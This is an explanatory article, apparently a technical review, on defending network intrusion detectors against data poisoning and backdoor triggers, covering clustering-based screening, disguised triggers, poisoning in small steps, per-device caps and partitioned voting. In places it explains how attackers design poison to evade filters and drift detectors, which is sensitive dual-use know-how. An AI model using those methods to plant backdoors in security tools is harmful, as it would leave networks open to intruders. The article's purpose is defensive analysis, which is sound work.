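- The trigger uses features that matter a great deal to the detector, since triggers in unimportant features rarely work.
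- Poisoned records resemble one another in those features.
- There are few of them, so the largest group of benign records is clean.

The defence doesn't need a trusted set, and the final detector can be of any type. It works as follows:

1. Fit a simple decision tree to part of the data and keep only the features that best separate benign from malicious records. For traffic, this reduced about 1,100 features to 4.
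2. Group the benign records by density in those four features, using an algorithm called OPTICS. It finds crowded regions and chooses the number of clusters itself. One experiment produced about 700 clusters.
3. Start a clean set with the largest cluster and all the malicious records, and train a model on it.
4. Measure the model's average loss on each remaining cluster. The loss is a number that rises as the model's predictions get further from the labels.
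5. Add the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the clean set, retrain, and score the rest again.
6. Repeat until the clean set contains 80% of the clusters.
7. Discard the remaining clusters or patch them, then train the final detector with all its features.

Patching keeps a suspicious record but replaces its most important features with values drawn at random from the clean set. This should destroy the trigger while saving whatever else the detector could learn from the record.

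High loss reveals the poisoned records because the trigger in the 2023 attack resembles the botnet's own connections. A model trained only on clean records classifies the poisoned ones as malicious, although they are labeled benign. Malicious records falsely labeled benign would probably have a high loss for the same reason, but the researchers did not test this.

### A worked example

Suppose the office in the earlier example has 10,000 training rows, 500 of them malicious. The harmless timing pattern that the camera added might not raise the loss at all, so suppose the attacker instead makes the camera add connections resembling botnet traffic to 100 of its uploads. The office also has a lift controller that contacts a maintenance company abroad once a month in short, regular bursts, much as an infected machine contacts the botnet's controller.

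Density clustering divides the 9,500 benign rows into ten clusters. For a benign row, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to "benign". A row with p = 0.97 has a loss of 0.03, and one with p = 0.08 has a loss of 2.53. The defence adds one cluster per round here, which keeps the example short.

| Cluster | Rows | Loss in the first round | Loss in the last round | Outcome |
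|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 5,200 | Starting cluster | | Kept |
| Email | 1,400 | 0.03 | Already added | Kept |
| Ordinary camera uploads | 900 | 0.06 | Already added | Kept |
| Video calls | 700 | 0.11 | Already added | Kept |
| Software updates | 500 | 0.15 | Already added | Kept |
| Printers | 300 | 0.25 | Already added | Kept |
| File server | 200 | 0.36 | Already added | Kept |
| Door-entry readers | 150 | 2.30 | 0.22 | Kept |
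| Poisoned camera uploads | 100 | 2.12 | 2.30 | Discarded |
| Lift controller | 50 | 2.53 | 2.41 | Discarded |

The door-entry readers show why the defence retrains the model after each round. At first their traffic looks more suspicious than the poisoned uploads, because the model has been trained only on web browsing. Once the model has also been trained on traffic from printers and cameras, which send similar short messages, the readers' loss drops and they become the eighth cluster in the clean set. The defence then stops, with 80% of the clusters in the clean set.

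The screening has removed all 100 poisoned rows, but also everything the detector could have learned about the lift controller. The trained detector gives the controller's traffic only about a 9% chance of being benign, so it will raise an alarm every month when the lift reports to the maintenance company. If analysts then set the detector to ignore the lift controller, an intruder who breaks into that device can use it without raising an alarm.

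Patching might not help much. It would keep the lift controller's rows in the training set but replace their four most important features with values copied from web browsing or email. The detector still wouldn't learn that the original combination of values is normal for a lift.

The defence always discards the last 20%, so it would discard two clusters in the example even if the camera had sent no poisoned data. A discarded cluster is therefore not evidence that anyone poisoned the data.

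### Results on botnet traffic

Severi and colleagues tested the defence against the attack some of them had published a year earlier, using CTU-13, the dataset of real malware and university traffic. The table shows results, averaged over several runs, for gradient-boosted trees and the more conspicuous form of the trigger.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, discarding | Attack success, patching | F1, discarding | F1, patching | False positives, discarding | False positives, patching |
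|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.21% | 0.08% |
| 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 11.0% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 85.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.18% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 0% | 11.0% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02% | 0.00% |

Discarding almost eliminated the backdoor, and patching cut its success rate to 11% or less. This is the best published evidence that screening can stop a clean-label attack on a traffic classifier. However, the researchers chose the 80% cut-off because it worked well in these experiments, and they didn't test poisoning rates below 0.1%. A trigger built to blend in is much harder to remove (see the next section).

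In the 2023 paper, the same type of detector had an F1 score of 0.96 with neither poison nor a defence. With discarding, the score stayed close to that at three of the five poisoning rates but fell to 0.86 or 0.87 at the other two. The scores showed no steady trend as the amount of poison increased, so the loss probably depends on which honest clusters happened to end up in the last 20%. Patching gave more consistent scores, though it beat discarding at only two of the five rates.

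If the detector still caught about 93% of attacks, the fall in its score from 0.96 to 0.86 would mean that roughly one in five of its alarms was false. Without the defence, about one in 250 was false.

Discarding harmed neural networks far more than trees. The F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.97 in the paper's main discussion of drawbacks are for trees. An appendix shows that discarding left the neural network with scores between 0.46 and 0.65, compared with 0.93 for an undefended network in the 2023 paper. The defended network's false-positive rate was between 0.8% and 1.6%. The defence can be applied to any type of model, but on this evidence an operator should use it only with trees.

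To discard less data, Severi and colleagues also tried rejecting only the clusters whose loss fell unusually sharply once the model had trained on them, instead of the last 20% of clusters. This kept F1 at about 0.97 and false positives at 0.01% or below. But at poisoning rates of 0.5% and above, the attack still succeeded 30% to 53% of the time.

The benefit of patching did not extend to a second type of data, malicious Windows programs. With patching, attack success ranged from 25% to 68%, sometimes higher than with no defence. Discarding reduced it to between 6% and 21%.

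### Why false alarms decide whether a method is usable

Harmless traffic vastly outnumbers attacks, so even a tiny false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. In *Data Sanitization*, an earlier paper on voting, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues give the counts for their busiest server. After screening, Anagram caught all 99 attack packets with a false-positive rate of 0.10%, but raised 776 false alerts, about eight for every real one. Payl caught 76 of the packets. Its false-positive rate of 6.64% implies about 51,000 false alerts, but the paper reports 70,392.

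The same paper warns that screening can raise the false-positive rate because it removes rare but legitimate events. A backup that runs once a week would appear in only one or two of the 100 slices, so nearly every micro-model would vote against it. On one server, however, screening cut Payl's false-positive rate from 64% to 2.4% because it removed a faulty part of the model that had been rejecting ordinary packets of one length.

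Cretu and colleagues suggest sending suspicious packets to a heavily monitored copy of the server to confirm whether they do harm. If the copy is 44 times slower than the original, Anagram's false alerts would lengthen the average response time by about 4%, but Payl's would nearly quadruple it. This could work for a web server but would be harder for an office full of cameras and lift controllers, since the operator would need a monitored copy of each.

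Most operators rely on people instead. For every million benign rows a CTU-13 detector examined, discarding would produce 200 to 2,100 false alarms with trees and 8,300 to 16,200 with the neural network. If a network produced a million rows a day and an analyst needed five minutes per alarm, 2,100 alarms would take 175 hours of work a day. Severi and colleagues point out that false alarms also interrupt customers' normal operations. They reject defences with mathematical guarantees, including partitioned training, which a later section covers, largely for this reason.

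The operator would face this drawback every time it retrained, whether or not anyone had poisoned the data. If poisoning is rare, most of the traffic that screening discards over the years will be legitimate. Before adopting a screening method, an operator should therefore test it on its own data and compare the number of false alarms with and without screening. It should make this comparison for each device, because the average may barely change even if one device, such as a lift controller, now triggers a false alarm every time it is used.

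It is also better to quarantine suspicious clusters than to delete them. Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022) include human review in the method they describe in *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, although it screens records of programs' requests to the operating system rather than traffic. They expect normal data to form a single dense cluster. If there is only one cluster, the method removes the stray points around it. If there are more, an expert is called in. In their tests, this restored accuracy to about its original level, even when the attacker had added one malicious sample for every five benign ones.

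Traffic is too varied for the single-cluster rule, but an expert could review the clusters left over by the 2024 defence, which would number about 140 out of 700. Testing the trained model first might shorten the list, because the diagnosis can guide data cleaning, as Spelter and colleagues propose.

For each cluster, the reviewer would check which devices produced it and whether anyone can explain the traffic. The maintenance company could confirm the lift controller's monthly calls, and the operator could then put those 50 rows back. Nobody could give a good reason for a camera to behave like a botnet, so the operator should keep its 100 rows out and investigate the camera.

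## What screening misses when the trigger looks like normal traffic

The camera in the last example was easy to suspect because its poisoned uploads looked like botnet traffic. The harmless timing pattern in the first office example is harder to catch. The 100 rows that contain it are valid traffic with correct labels, and a camera's timing can change for ordinary reasons such as a new video setting. Screening works only if poisoned rows differ measurably from clean ones. Some difference always remains, because the detector has to learn the trigger, but clean rows also differ from one another in many ways, and the screening method has to identify the difference that comes from the trigger.

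### Triggers and natural patterns

Defenders often treat poisoned records as outliers and borrow methods from robust statistics, the study of drawing sound conclusions from partly corrupted data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out that these methods' guarantees depend on knowing how clean data is distributed. Nobody knows this for photographs, and without that knowledge, they argue, a trigger is indistinguishable from patterns that occur naturally in the data.

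They give two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels alone. A classifier trained on the result tended to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. A photograph collection could easily contain cats in hats, so it isn't obvious that a screening method should remove them. In the other, they left the training set unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make the classifier answer "tennis ball", so an attacker could use the ball as a trigger without poisoning any data.

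Traffic classifiers also have natural triggers. Severi and colleagues report that one kind of trigger fooled their neural network without poisoning, and they put that case outside the scope of their 2024 defence. The botnet classifier that learned to rely on RST packets in CIC-IDS2017 had a similar weakness, caused by mistakes in the dataset.

Khaddaj and colleagues support their argument with photographic examples rather than a proof. Traffic has more formal structure than photographs because protocols define which packets are valid, but protocols don't specify behavior such as how often an office camera should upload a clip. Validity checks therefore help only against poisoned traffic that breaks protocol rules, and the altered capture files in PCAP-Backdoor produced no warnings in Wireshark.

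The argument also covers only the contents of the records, and not outside evidence such as the maintenance company's word about the lift controller.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume about attacks or honest data and describe how each can fail. The last column below applies their analysis to traffic.

| Assumption | Methods that rely on it | How it fails | Does it hold for traffic? |
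|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and honest records separate inside a neural network | Activation clustering, spectral signatures | An attacker who knows the method designs poison that doesn't separate | Uncertain for neural networks, and irrelevant to decision trees |
| The trigger has a known form, such as a small patch | Several methods for images | The attacker uses another form, such as a hat | No, since a trigger can be in timing, sizes or extra connections |
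| Poisoned records don't help a model to classify honest ones | Methods that remove records in conflict with the rest | Clean-label poison can be compatible with honest records | Probably only for triggers that resemble attacks |
| Patterns shared by many records are enough for good accuracy | Partitioned training | Rare patterns matter too | Doubtful, given devices like the lift controller |

The 2024 clustering defence depends on an assumption close to the third one, so it is better suited to triggers that resemble attacks than to the camera's timing pattern.

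Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the training data. Take a training record that contains the pattern, and train models without that record but with k others that contain it. Let g(k) be the average score these models give to the record's label. The pattern's strength is the effect of adding one more such record:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

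To work, a backdoor has to raise the score. If the score is 0.1 with no poisoned records and 0.9 with 100 of them, each record adds 0.008 on average, so the strength must reach at least 0.008 at some point as records are added. An attacker who weakens the pattern to hide it also weakens the backdoor.

They tested the idea on small photographs in ten classes. For each attack, they trained 100,000 models on random parts of the data to estimate how strong the patterns were, then usually removed the 10% of images with the highest suspicion scores. The table shows how often the final model correctly classified images with the trigger after clean-label attacks. In the first two rows, the attacker also distorted the poisoned images to make the trigger easier to learn.

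| Attack and poisoning rate | No screening | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Strongest-pattern method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and distortion, 1.5% | 76% | 83% | 85% | 84% |
| Trigger and distortion, 5% | 42% | 51% | 86% | 85% |
| Trigger only, 5% | 72% | 73% | 83% | 84% |
| Trigger only, 10% | 52% | 57% | 72% | 85% |

The new method did well against all four attacks but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by two or three percentage points. Spectral signatures did about as well against three of the four and needed far less computation.

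The strongest-pattern method may well be less effective on traffic. In a clean-label attack on an intrusion detector, the poisoned training rows are benign, and a model would probably classify them as benign with or without the trigger. If so, g(0) is already close to its maximum, and the pattern's measured strength would be small. The backdoor changes how the model classifies malicious rows with the trigger, but the training set contains no such rows.

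Legitimate patterns can also be strong. Khaddaj and colleagues mention a rare dog breed, for which the model's accuracy improves rapidly with each extra photograph. The lift controller's 50 rows are a similar case, so the method might remove them first.

The assumption also failed in one of their eight experiments, because each model's half of the data already contained so much poison that one more poisoned image made no difference. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem, but the researchers could diagnose it only because they knew which images were poisoned, which an operator wouldn't know.

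The method is also hard to scale because it estimates the effect of every training record on every other. For 10 million flows, it would produce 100 trillion estimates, or 400 terabytes at four bytes each.

### Poison designed to pass several filters

An attacker who knows a filter's assumptions can plan around them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed poison to get past five common filters, which remove records with:

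- a large distance from the average of their class
- a large distance from that average along the line between the two class averages
- a high loss under a model trained on all the data
- a poor fit to the main patterns in the data
- a large distance to their fifth-nearest neighbour

The attacker could add poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender removed the most suspicious 5% of each class and then trained a linear classifier, which decides by adding up weighted features.

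Filters that judge a record by its neighbours are easy to fool with repetition. If an attacker inserts 100 nearly identical records, each has 99 close neighbours and looks normal, however far the group is from everything else. Koh and colleagues prove that, for common linear classifiers and a fixed filter of a suitable shape, copies of two different records, one in each class, can produce the same model as a more varied attack of the same size.

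Filters based on class averages are harder to fool, since 3% of the data can't move an average very far. To get past them, the attacker searches for the most harmful records that stay within the filter's limits.

The researchers ran each filter separately on the same poisoned data. The last column shows the error rate under whichever filter protected the classifier best.

| Dataset | Error, clean training data | Error, 3% poison and the best filter |
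|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam email) | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.7% | Little change |

One of the attacks raised the error on the Enron data to 17% with only 27 seconds of computing. None of the older attacks the researchers tried could evade the filters, so a filter that stops published attacks may still fail against one designed to evade it.

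These experiments differ in several ways from a backdoor in an intrusion detector. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The loss filter, but not the others, became much more effective when the defender trained the classifier in a way the attacker did not expect. The poisoned records could have false labels, and they reduced overall accuracy, which an operator would probably notice. The text attacks had to use whole numbers for word counts, but traffic restricts an attacker much more, because the same few packets determine dozens of features at once.

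A backdoor doesn't need to change a model nearly as much as an attack on overall accuracy does. Koh and colleagues note that attacks aimed at a few specific inputs require less control over the training set.

Repetition also has a drawback for the attacker, because it creates the small groups of similar benign records that the 2024 defence looks for. Spreading the poison out would avoid this but leave isolated records that a nearest-neighbour filter could find. An operator might therefore benefit from using both methods, but this is only a plausible guess because Koh and colleagues did not test a clustering defence.

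### Triggers generated to resemble benign traffic

The best evidence on disguised triggers in traffic comes from the two papers by Severi and colleagues. In the 2023 attack, the conspicuous trigger was a run of real botnet connections. A second, generated trigger kept the values that most influenced the detector and replaced the others with values typical of benign traffic. A statistical model of how the fields depend on one another kept the results realistic, so that, for example, the number of bytes was plausible for the number of packets.

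The table compares the two triggers' results against the 2024 defence when the detector used gradient-boosted trees. The second and third columns give the share of poisoned rows still in the training set after the defence discarded the last 20% of clusters. The final column is for the gentler version, which discards only clusters whose loss falls unusually sharply.

| Poisoning rate | Conspicuous poison left | Generated poison left | Generated trigger's success, no defence | Generated trigger's success, gentler version |
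|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 31% | 30% | 36% |
| 0.5% | 2.7% | 50% | 42% | 41% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 49% | 52% | 39% |
| 2% | 0.01% | 38% | 51% | 46% |
| 5% | 0.03% | 65% | 62% | 43% |

The defence removed nearly all the conspicuous poison but left between a third and two-thirds of the generated poison. In the office example, about half of the camera's 100 poisoned rows would reach the detector. The gentler version had almost no effect at the two lowest rates.

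Severi and colleagues respond that the generated trigger was designed for stealth and has limited success even when some of it survives. With no defence in place, it succeeded less often than the conspicuous trigger at every poisoning rate. But a 30% chance of success may be enough for an intruder who can try several times.

The generated trigger may also be stronger than these figures suggest. In the 2023 paper, Severi and colleagues reported success above 80% against the same type of detector at rates of 0.5% and higher. That result is for one method of choosing the trigger's features, while the 2024 figures average two methods. The averaging can't easily explain the whole gap, because at a rate of 0.5% the second method would have had to succeed no more than about 4% of the time to bring the average down to 42%.

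The 2023 paper also offers direct evidence that its triggers are hard to see, but part of that evidence is weak. The researchers measured the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions, between the clean training set and the same set with 1% poison. The distance was well below 0.24, the normal distance between the training and test data. But almost any trigger would have passed this test at that rate, because about 99% of the two sets was the same. Even if the poisoned connections had looked nothing like clean ones, the distance would have been only about 0.07.

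The isolation forest test is more convincing because it scored individual rows. The method was nearly useless against every trigger, but it was no worse at detecting the generated trigger than the conspicuous one, so the disguise seems to matter mainly against better methods.

Severi and colleagues acknowledge that their model may generate connections that couldn't occur under TCP, which requires packets to follow a particular sequence. An operator who keeps the original packets could check for this. The check wouldn't catch a trigger that a device had really sent, and the researchers suggest that attackers could run the same check and discard any connections that fail.

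They also describe, but did not test, an adaptive attack on their defence. The attacker would base the trigger on both important and unimportant features, so that the poisoned rows would be less likely to cluster. The backdoor would probably work less often, but the attacker could choose how much success to give up for a lower risk of discovery.

### The defence test in PCAP-Backdoor

Chathoth and Lee describe their backdoor as difficult to detect, based on a test with activation clustering. They took a backdoored neural network that sorts traffic into benign traffic and three types of attack, and collected the samples it classified as benign. Some really were benign, and the others were attacks with the trigger. The method should have put the two groups in separate clusters, but they found the triggered attacks in both clusters.

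They also calculated the silhouette score, which measures how distinct clusters are. For one sample, the score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance from the nearest other cluster. The overall score is the average for all samples and can't exceed 1. It was 0.62 for two clusters, 0.73 for three and 0.72 for four. Chathoth and Lee took the lower score for two clusters as a further sign that the method had failed.

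The scores don't show much. A score of 0.62 means a typical sample is about 2.6 times as far from the other cluster as from its own, so the two clusters were fairly distinct. The higher score for three clusters may only mean that benign traffic has more than one natural group. The triggered attacks could also have formed their own cluster in that split, but the paper shows where they fell only for the split into two.

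A more serious problem is that Chathoth and Lee clustered triggered attacks, which an operator would see only after putting the detector into service. Screening takes place before training, when the poisoned records are benign recordings from the attacker's device. The experiment can't show whether these records would blend in even better, since they are benign, or form an obvious cluster.

The experiment also tests only one defence, which was designed for images. A better experiment would cluster all the training rows labelled benign, count how many of the poisoned ones ended up together, and repeat the test with the 2024 defence. Until someone does this, the paper is evidence that a backdoor can survive one kind of inspection after training, but it doesn't show that screening would have missed the poison.

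### Poisoning in small steps

Regular retraining lets an attacker shift an anomaly detector a little at a time. Suppose a detector accepts camera uploads up to 20% larger than last week's, and retrains every week on whatever it accepted. An attacker who wants to smuggle out ten times the normal volume could get there in 13 weeks by increasing the uploads 20% a week, or in 48 weeks at 5% a week. Either way, each week's traffic would look normal compared with the week before.

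Rubinstein and colleagues showed in 2009 that an attacker could shift a network anomaly detector in this way over successive retrainings. Their detector used principal component analysis, which held up well when Ozbek and colleagues added random attack samples to water-treatment data. A detector that tolerates accidental contamination may still be vulnerable to an attacker who chooses the data carefully.

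The evidence on auto-encoders is mixed. Kravchik and Shabtai found them harder to shift in earlier work, but *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated poisoning attacks on auto-encoders that monitor industrial control systems. The attacker in that paper controls one or more sensors and knows everything about the detector. For example, the attacker might report a low water level when a tank is full, so that the tank overflows without an alarm.

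The operator retrains only on readings that raised no alarm, so every false reading has to stay within the detector's current limits. The poison also must not make the retrained detector raise alarms about normal readings, because that would attract attention. In a physical process, the controller also responds to false readings by opening valves or starting pumps, and Kravchik and colleagues expected these responses to make poison easier to detect and less effective. An attacker using an office camera would probably have an easier time, because the rest of the network hardly reacts to the size of the camera's uploads.

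Refusing to retrain isn't practical. Kravchik and colleagues cite research on two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed, in which natural drift alone made a detector trained on the older data useless.

In May 2025, security agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand advised operators that slow change in data suggests natural drift, while abrupt change suggests an attack. This is a reasonable guide to what to investigate first, but an operator who treated it as a rule would miss an attacker who imitates drift by poisoning the data in small steps. The operator would also investigate a software update that can change the traffic of a hundred uncompromised cameras overnight.

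Comparing new traffic with a fixed, older sample as well as with last week's would help. Growing at 5% a week, the camera's uploads would be about 3.6 times their original size after six months, which is easy to notice. Legitimate drift also adds up over six months, so the operator still has to find the cause, and comparing similar devices helps with that. If one camera has drifted and 19 others of the same model have not, a software update or a change in the season is unlikely to be the cause.

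### What a clean result supports

When screening finds nothing suspicious, the operator can say only that a particular method, with particular settings, found no records of the kind it is designed to detect. With the 2024 defence, the operator can call the result clean only after a reviewer has found an innocent explanation for the traffic in every discarded cluster.

The operator can learn more by testing the method on its own traffic. It can add known poisoned rows to a copy of the training set and count how many the method removes, repeating the test at several poisoning rates and with both conspicuous and disguised triggers. The operator should never use the copy to train a working detector.

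Suppose the office tries this with 10,000 rows, and screening removes 98 of 100 conspicuous rows but only 40 of 100 disguised ones. Removing 40 may be enough if somebody reviews them and notices that they all came from one camera, since the operator can then exclude everything else the camera sent. If software deletes the 40 without a review, the other 60 stay in the training set. That is a poisoning rate of 0.6%, well above the lowest rates at which backdoors have worked.

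After such a test, the operator could reasonably report that screening would probably have removed a trigger resembling botnet traffic at a rate of 1%, but missed most of a trigger built to resemble benign traffic. The test would not show that the training set is free of backdoors or that the devices that supplied the data can be trusted.

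## Limiting what any one source can teach the model

In the last example, screening left 60 of the camera's 100 disguised rows in the training set. The operator doesn't know which rows they are, but it can still limit how much they change the detector's output. It can restrict how much traffic each source supplies, or train several models and keep each source out of most of them.

### Dragging an average

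The clearest mathematical results are for a very simple anomaly detector. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that stores the average of past traffic and raises an alarm when a new record is further than a fixed distance, r, from that average. Because normal traffic changes, the detector updates the average after every record it accepts:

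new average = old average + (new record − old average) / n

Here n is roughly the number of records in the detector's memory. The detector doesn't learn from records that raise an alarm, so the attacker's best choice is a record exactly r away from the average, in the direction of the planned attack. Each such record moves the average by r/n. If all the traffic comes from the attacker, i records move it by ir/n.

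Suppose the average camera upload is 10,000 bytes, r is 2,000 and n is 1,000. An attacker who wants to send 18,000 bytes without an alarm has to raise the average by 6,000 bytes, or three times r, to 16,000. This takes 3,000 uploads. If the detector never discarded old records, the attacker would need at least n(e³ − 1) uploads, or about 19,000, but the detector would also adapt more and more slowly to legitimate changes.

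The result is very different if honest traffic keeps arriving. Let ν be the attacker's share of the traffic and d the distance the average has already moved. Per record, the attacker pushes the average forward by νr/n on average, and honest traffic pulls it back by (1 − ν)d/n. The two cancel out when

d = r × ν / (1 − ν)

On average, the attacker can't get past this point, however long the attack lasts. An attack that needs a larger shift fails. One sentence in the paper has this inequality reversed.

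| Attacker's share of the traffic | Furthest shift, as a multiple of r | Largest upload accepted in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 12,105 bytes |
| 10% | 0.11 | 12,222 bytes |
| 20% | 0.25 | 12,500 bytes |
| 50% | 1 | 14,000 bytes |
| 75% | 3 | 18,000 bytes |

An attacker's influence on an average depends on their share of the traffic used to compute it. If the detector keeps a separate average for each camera, an attacker who controls one camera supplies all the traffic for that camera's average and can shift it gradually without limit. If the detector keeps one average for 20 equally active cameras of the same model, the same attacker supplies only 5% of the traffic.

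The bound assumes that the detector starts with clean traffic, that r never changes and that the average of honest traffic stays the same. The last assumption is a problem because operators retrain detectors to follow changes in honest traffic. The attacker may know everything about the detector and its training data.

The formula above also assumes that the detector accepts every honest record. In practice, as the average moves, some honest records fall outside the limit and stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a second version, in which the detector returns to a safe earlier state if its false alarm rate exceeds a cap, α. This version also assumes that honest traffic is symmetrical along the direction of the attack. The bound becomes

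d ≤ r × (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With a 10% share and a 0.5% cap on the false alarm rate, the maximum shift rises only from 0.111 to 0.117 times r. To enforce the cap, an operator could hold back each day's traffic, measure the false alarm rate, and update the average only if the rate is within the cap.

Kloft and Laskov tested their analysis on 20 real exploits and on web requests recorded at a German research institute over ten days. With full control of the traffic, the attacker had to replace only 2% to 35% of a 250-request memory. With limited control, the formula predicted that the attacker would need 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. Simulated attacks agreed closely with these predictions: the hardest exploit failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, and the easiest failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%.

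In the earlier example of nine equally active devices, one device supplies 11% of the traffic, which would be enough for five of the 20 exploits. The comparison is rough, because the experiment used unencrypted web requests from more than a decade ago. The bound also applies only to detectors based on averages and has no equivalent for the neural networks and decision trees in the backdoor experiments.

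### Caps on each device

A cap limits how many flows the operator keeps from each device, usually by randomly sampling flows from the busiest devices. With at least 20 devices, the operator could limit each to 5% of the training data, just below the share needed for the easiest exploit. That limit is impossible with only nine devices, because their shares must add up to 100%.

Caps are much weaker against backdoors. In a training set of 10 million flows, a 5% cap allows 500,000 flows from one source, and Spelter and colleagues' backdoor would need only about 500. If the operator keeps a random tenth of a camera's flows, about 50 of 500 poisoned ones remain, but an attacker who expects this can poison ten times as many.

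A cap also depends on reliable device identity, since a device that can pose as ten devices gets ten allowances.

A test on a related kind of security data shows another weakness. *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) describes research at the security company F-Secure on a detector that looks for unusual cases of one program starting another. Each customer's computer reports how often it saw each pair of programs, and a server adds up the counts. To make a suspicious pair look common, the attacker has a compromised computer report a falsely high count.

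The researchers used reports from 3,149 computers, one of which was compromised. Giving every computer equal weight and discarding the highest 10% of counts for each pair did not stop the attack. At most five uncompromised computers had reported any targeted pair, so there was little genuine data to outweigh the false count. A cap on a camera's flows would have the same problem if no other device sends similar traffic.

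Stricter rules, which took the median count or discarded the highest half, stopped a lone attacker from inflating a pair's count. But when five compromised computers worked together, the attack succeeded against four of the five targeted pairs, and with ten it succeeded against all five. The rules also distorted the detector when nobody was attacking it, and could even move very suspicious pairs into the most ordinary category. Patel concludes that they aren't worth using for this detector.

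### Separate models and a majority vote

Cretu and colleagues used a vote to clean the data for a single detector. In partitioned training, the models that vote are themselves the detector. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give this procedure:

1. Compute a number from each training record with a fixed formula, and use it to assign the record to one of k partitions.
2. Train a separate model on each partition.
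3. Let every model classify each new record, and return the most common answer.

The formula in the first step must use only the record itself, so that an attacker who adds one record can't move any others to a different partition. Training must also be repeatable, so that a model whose partition hasn't changed gives exactly the same answers.

Under these conditions, adding or removing one record changes one partition, and so at most one model. In the worst case, that model's vote moves from the leading answer to the second, which reduces the lead by two. If the leading answer has a votes and the second has b, the answer is therefore guaranteed to stay the same unless the attacker adds or removes more than (a − b)/2 records, rounded down. This number can be one lower, depending on how the operator breaks ties.

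Suppose 101 models vote on a suspicious flow, and 70 call it malicious and 31 benign. The result holds against any 19 added training records, which could at worst narrow the vote to 51 to 50, but a 20th could reverse it. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because the old version disappears from one partition and the new one may appear in another. The guarantee therefore covers only nine altered records.

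According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, except those with natural triggers, which fool even models trained on clean data. The operator doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like.

The main drawback is that each model sees only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the number of training photographs that could be added or removed with at least half of the test images still classified correctly.

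| Partitions | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None, since the vote is right less than half the time |

More partitions raise the maximum possible guarantee but make the models worse, and here the second effect was larger. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify, 1,200 partitions still gave 96% accuracy and withstood 448 changes.

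Traffic may be more like the digits than the photographs, because detectors often have millions of flows and only two labels. But the guarantee is small compared with known attacks. To withstand 500 added flows, an operator would need at least 1,001 models that all gave the right answer. With 10 million flows, each model would train on about 10,000.

Accuracy would fall most on rare traffic. The lift controller's 50 rows would be spread over at most 50 of the 1,001 models, so at least 951 would be trained without any lift traffic.

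*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later strengthened this method's guarantee somewhat by using each record to train several models, according to a fixed plan. There may not be much more to gain. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partitioned voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

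### Keeping each device in one partition

A guarantee against 19 added records is of little use if one camera can send thousands. The same vote gives a more useful guarantee if the operator puts all of a device's records in the same partition.

Suppose an office has 220 devices and trains 11 models. One camera belongs to an attacker and supplies 500 poisoned flows.

| What the operator assigns | Poisoned flows in each model | Models the camera can affect |
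|---|---|---|
| Individual flows, at random | About 45 in every model | 11 |
| Whole devices, 20 to each model | 500 in one model, none in the others | 1 |

If the models vote 9 to 2 that a flow is malicious, the result stays the same even if three votes change. If the training data is split among the models by flow, three added flows therefore can't change the result. If it is split by device, three devices can't change it, even if everything they send is poisoned.

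Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, proved this for participants in federated learning. Their server assigns each participant to one group by user ID, trains a model for each group and takes a majority vote. They note that guarantees about individual records fail in this setting because one participant can poison any number of its own records. Applying the result to devices on an ordinary network is an inference, and none of their five test datasets contained network traffic.

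Some traffic features, such as the total traffic between a camera and a printer, combine packets from several devices. If the printer is in another partition, the camera can influence that partition's model by sending packets to the printer. To prevent this, the operator would have to compute features only from each device's own packets, or put devices that communicate with each other in the same partition. If the features are scaled using averages, the operator would also have to calculate those averages separately for each partition.

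The loss of accuracy depends on how much the devices differ. Cao and colleagues divided images of handwritten digits among 1,000 participants and trained 500 models. With 100 dishonest participants, the method guaranteed correct answers for 81% of the test images when the digits were evenly distributed, but for at most 74% when some participants' images were mostly of particular digits. Real devices differ much more than these participants did. A model trained without any cameras may flag every camera as suspicious, and if only one or two of the 11 models were trained with cameras, the others will outvote them.

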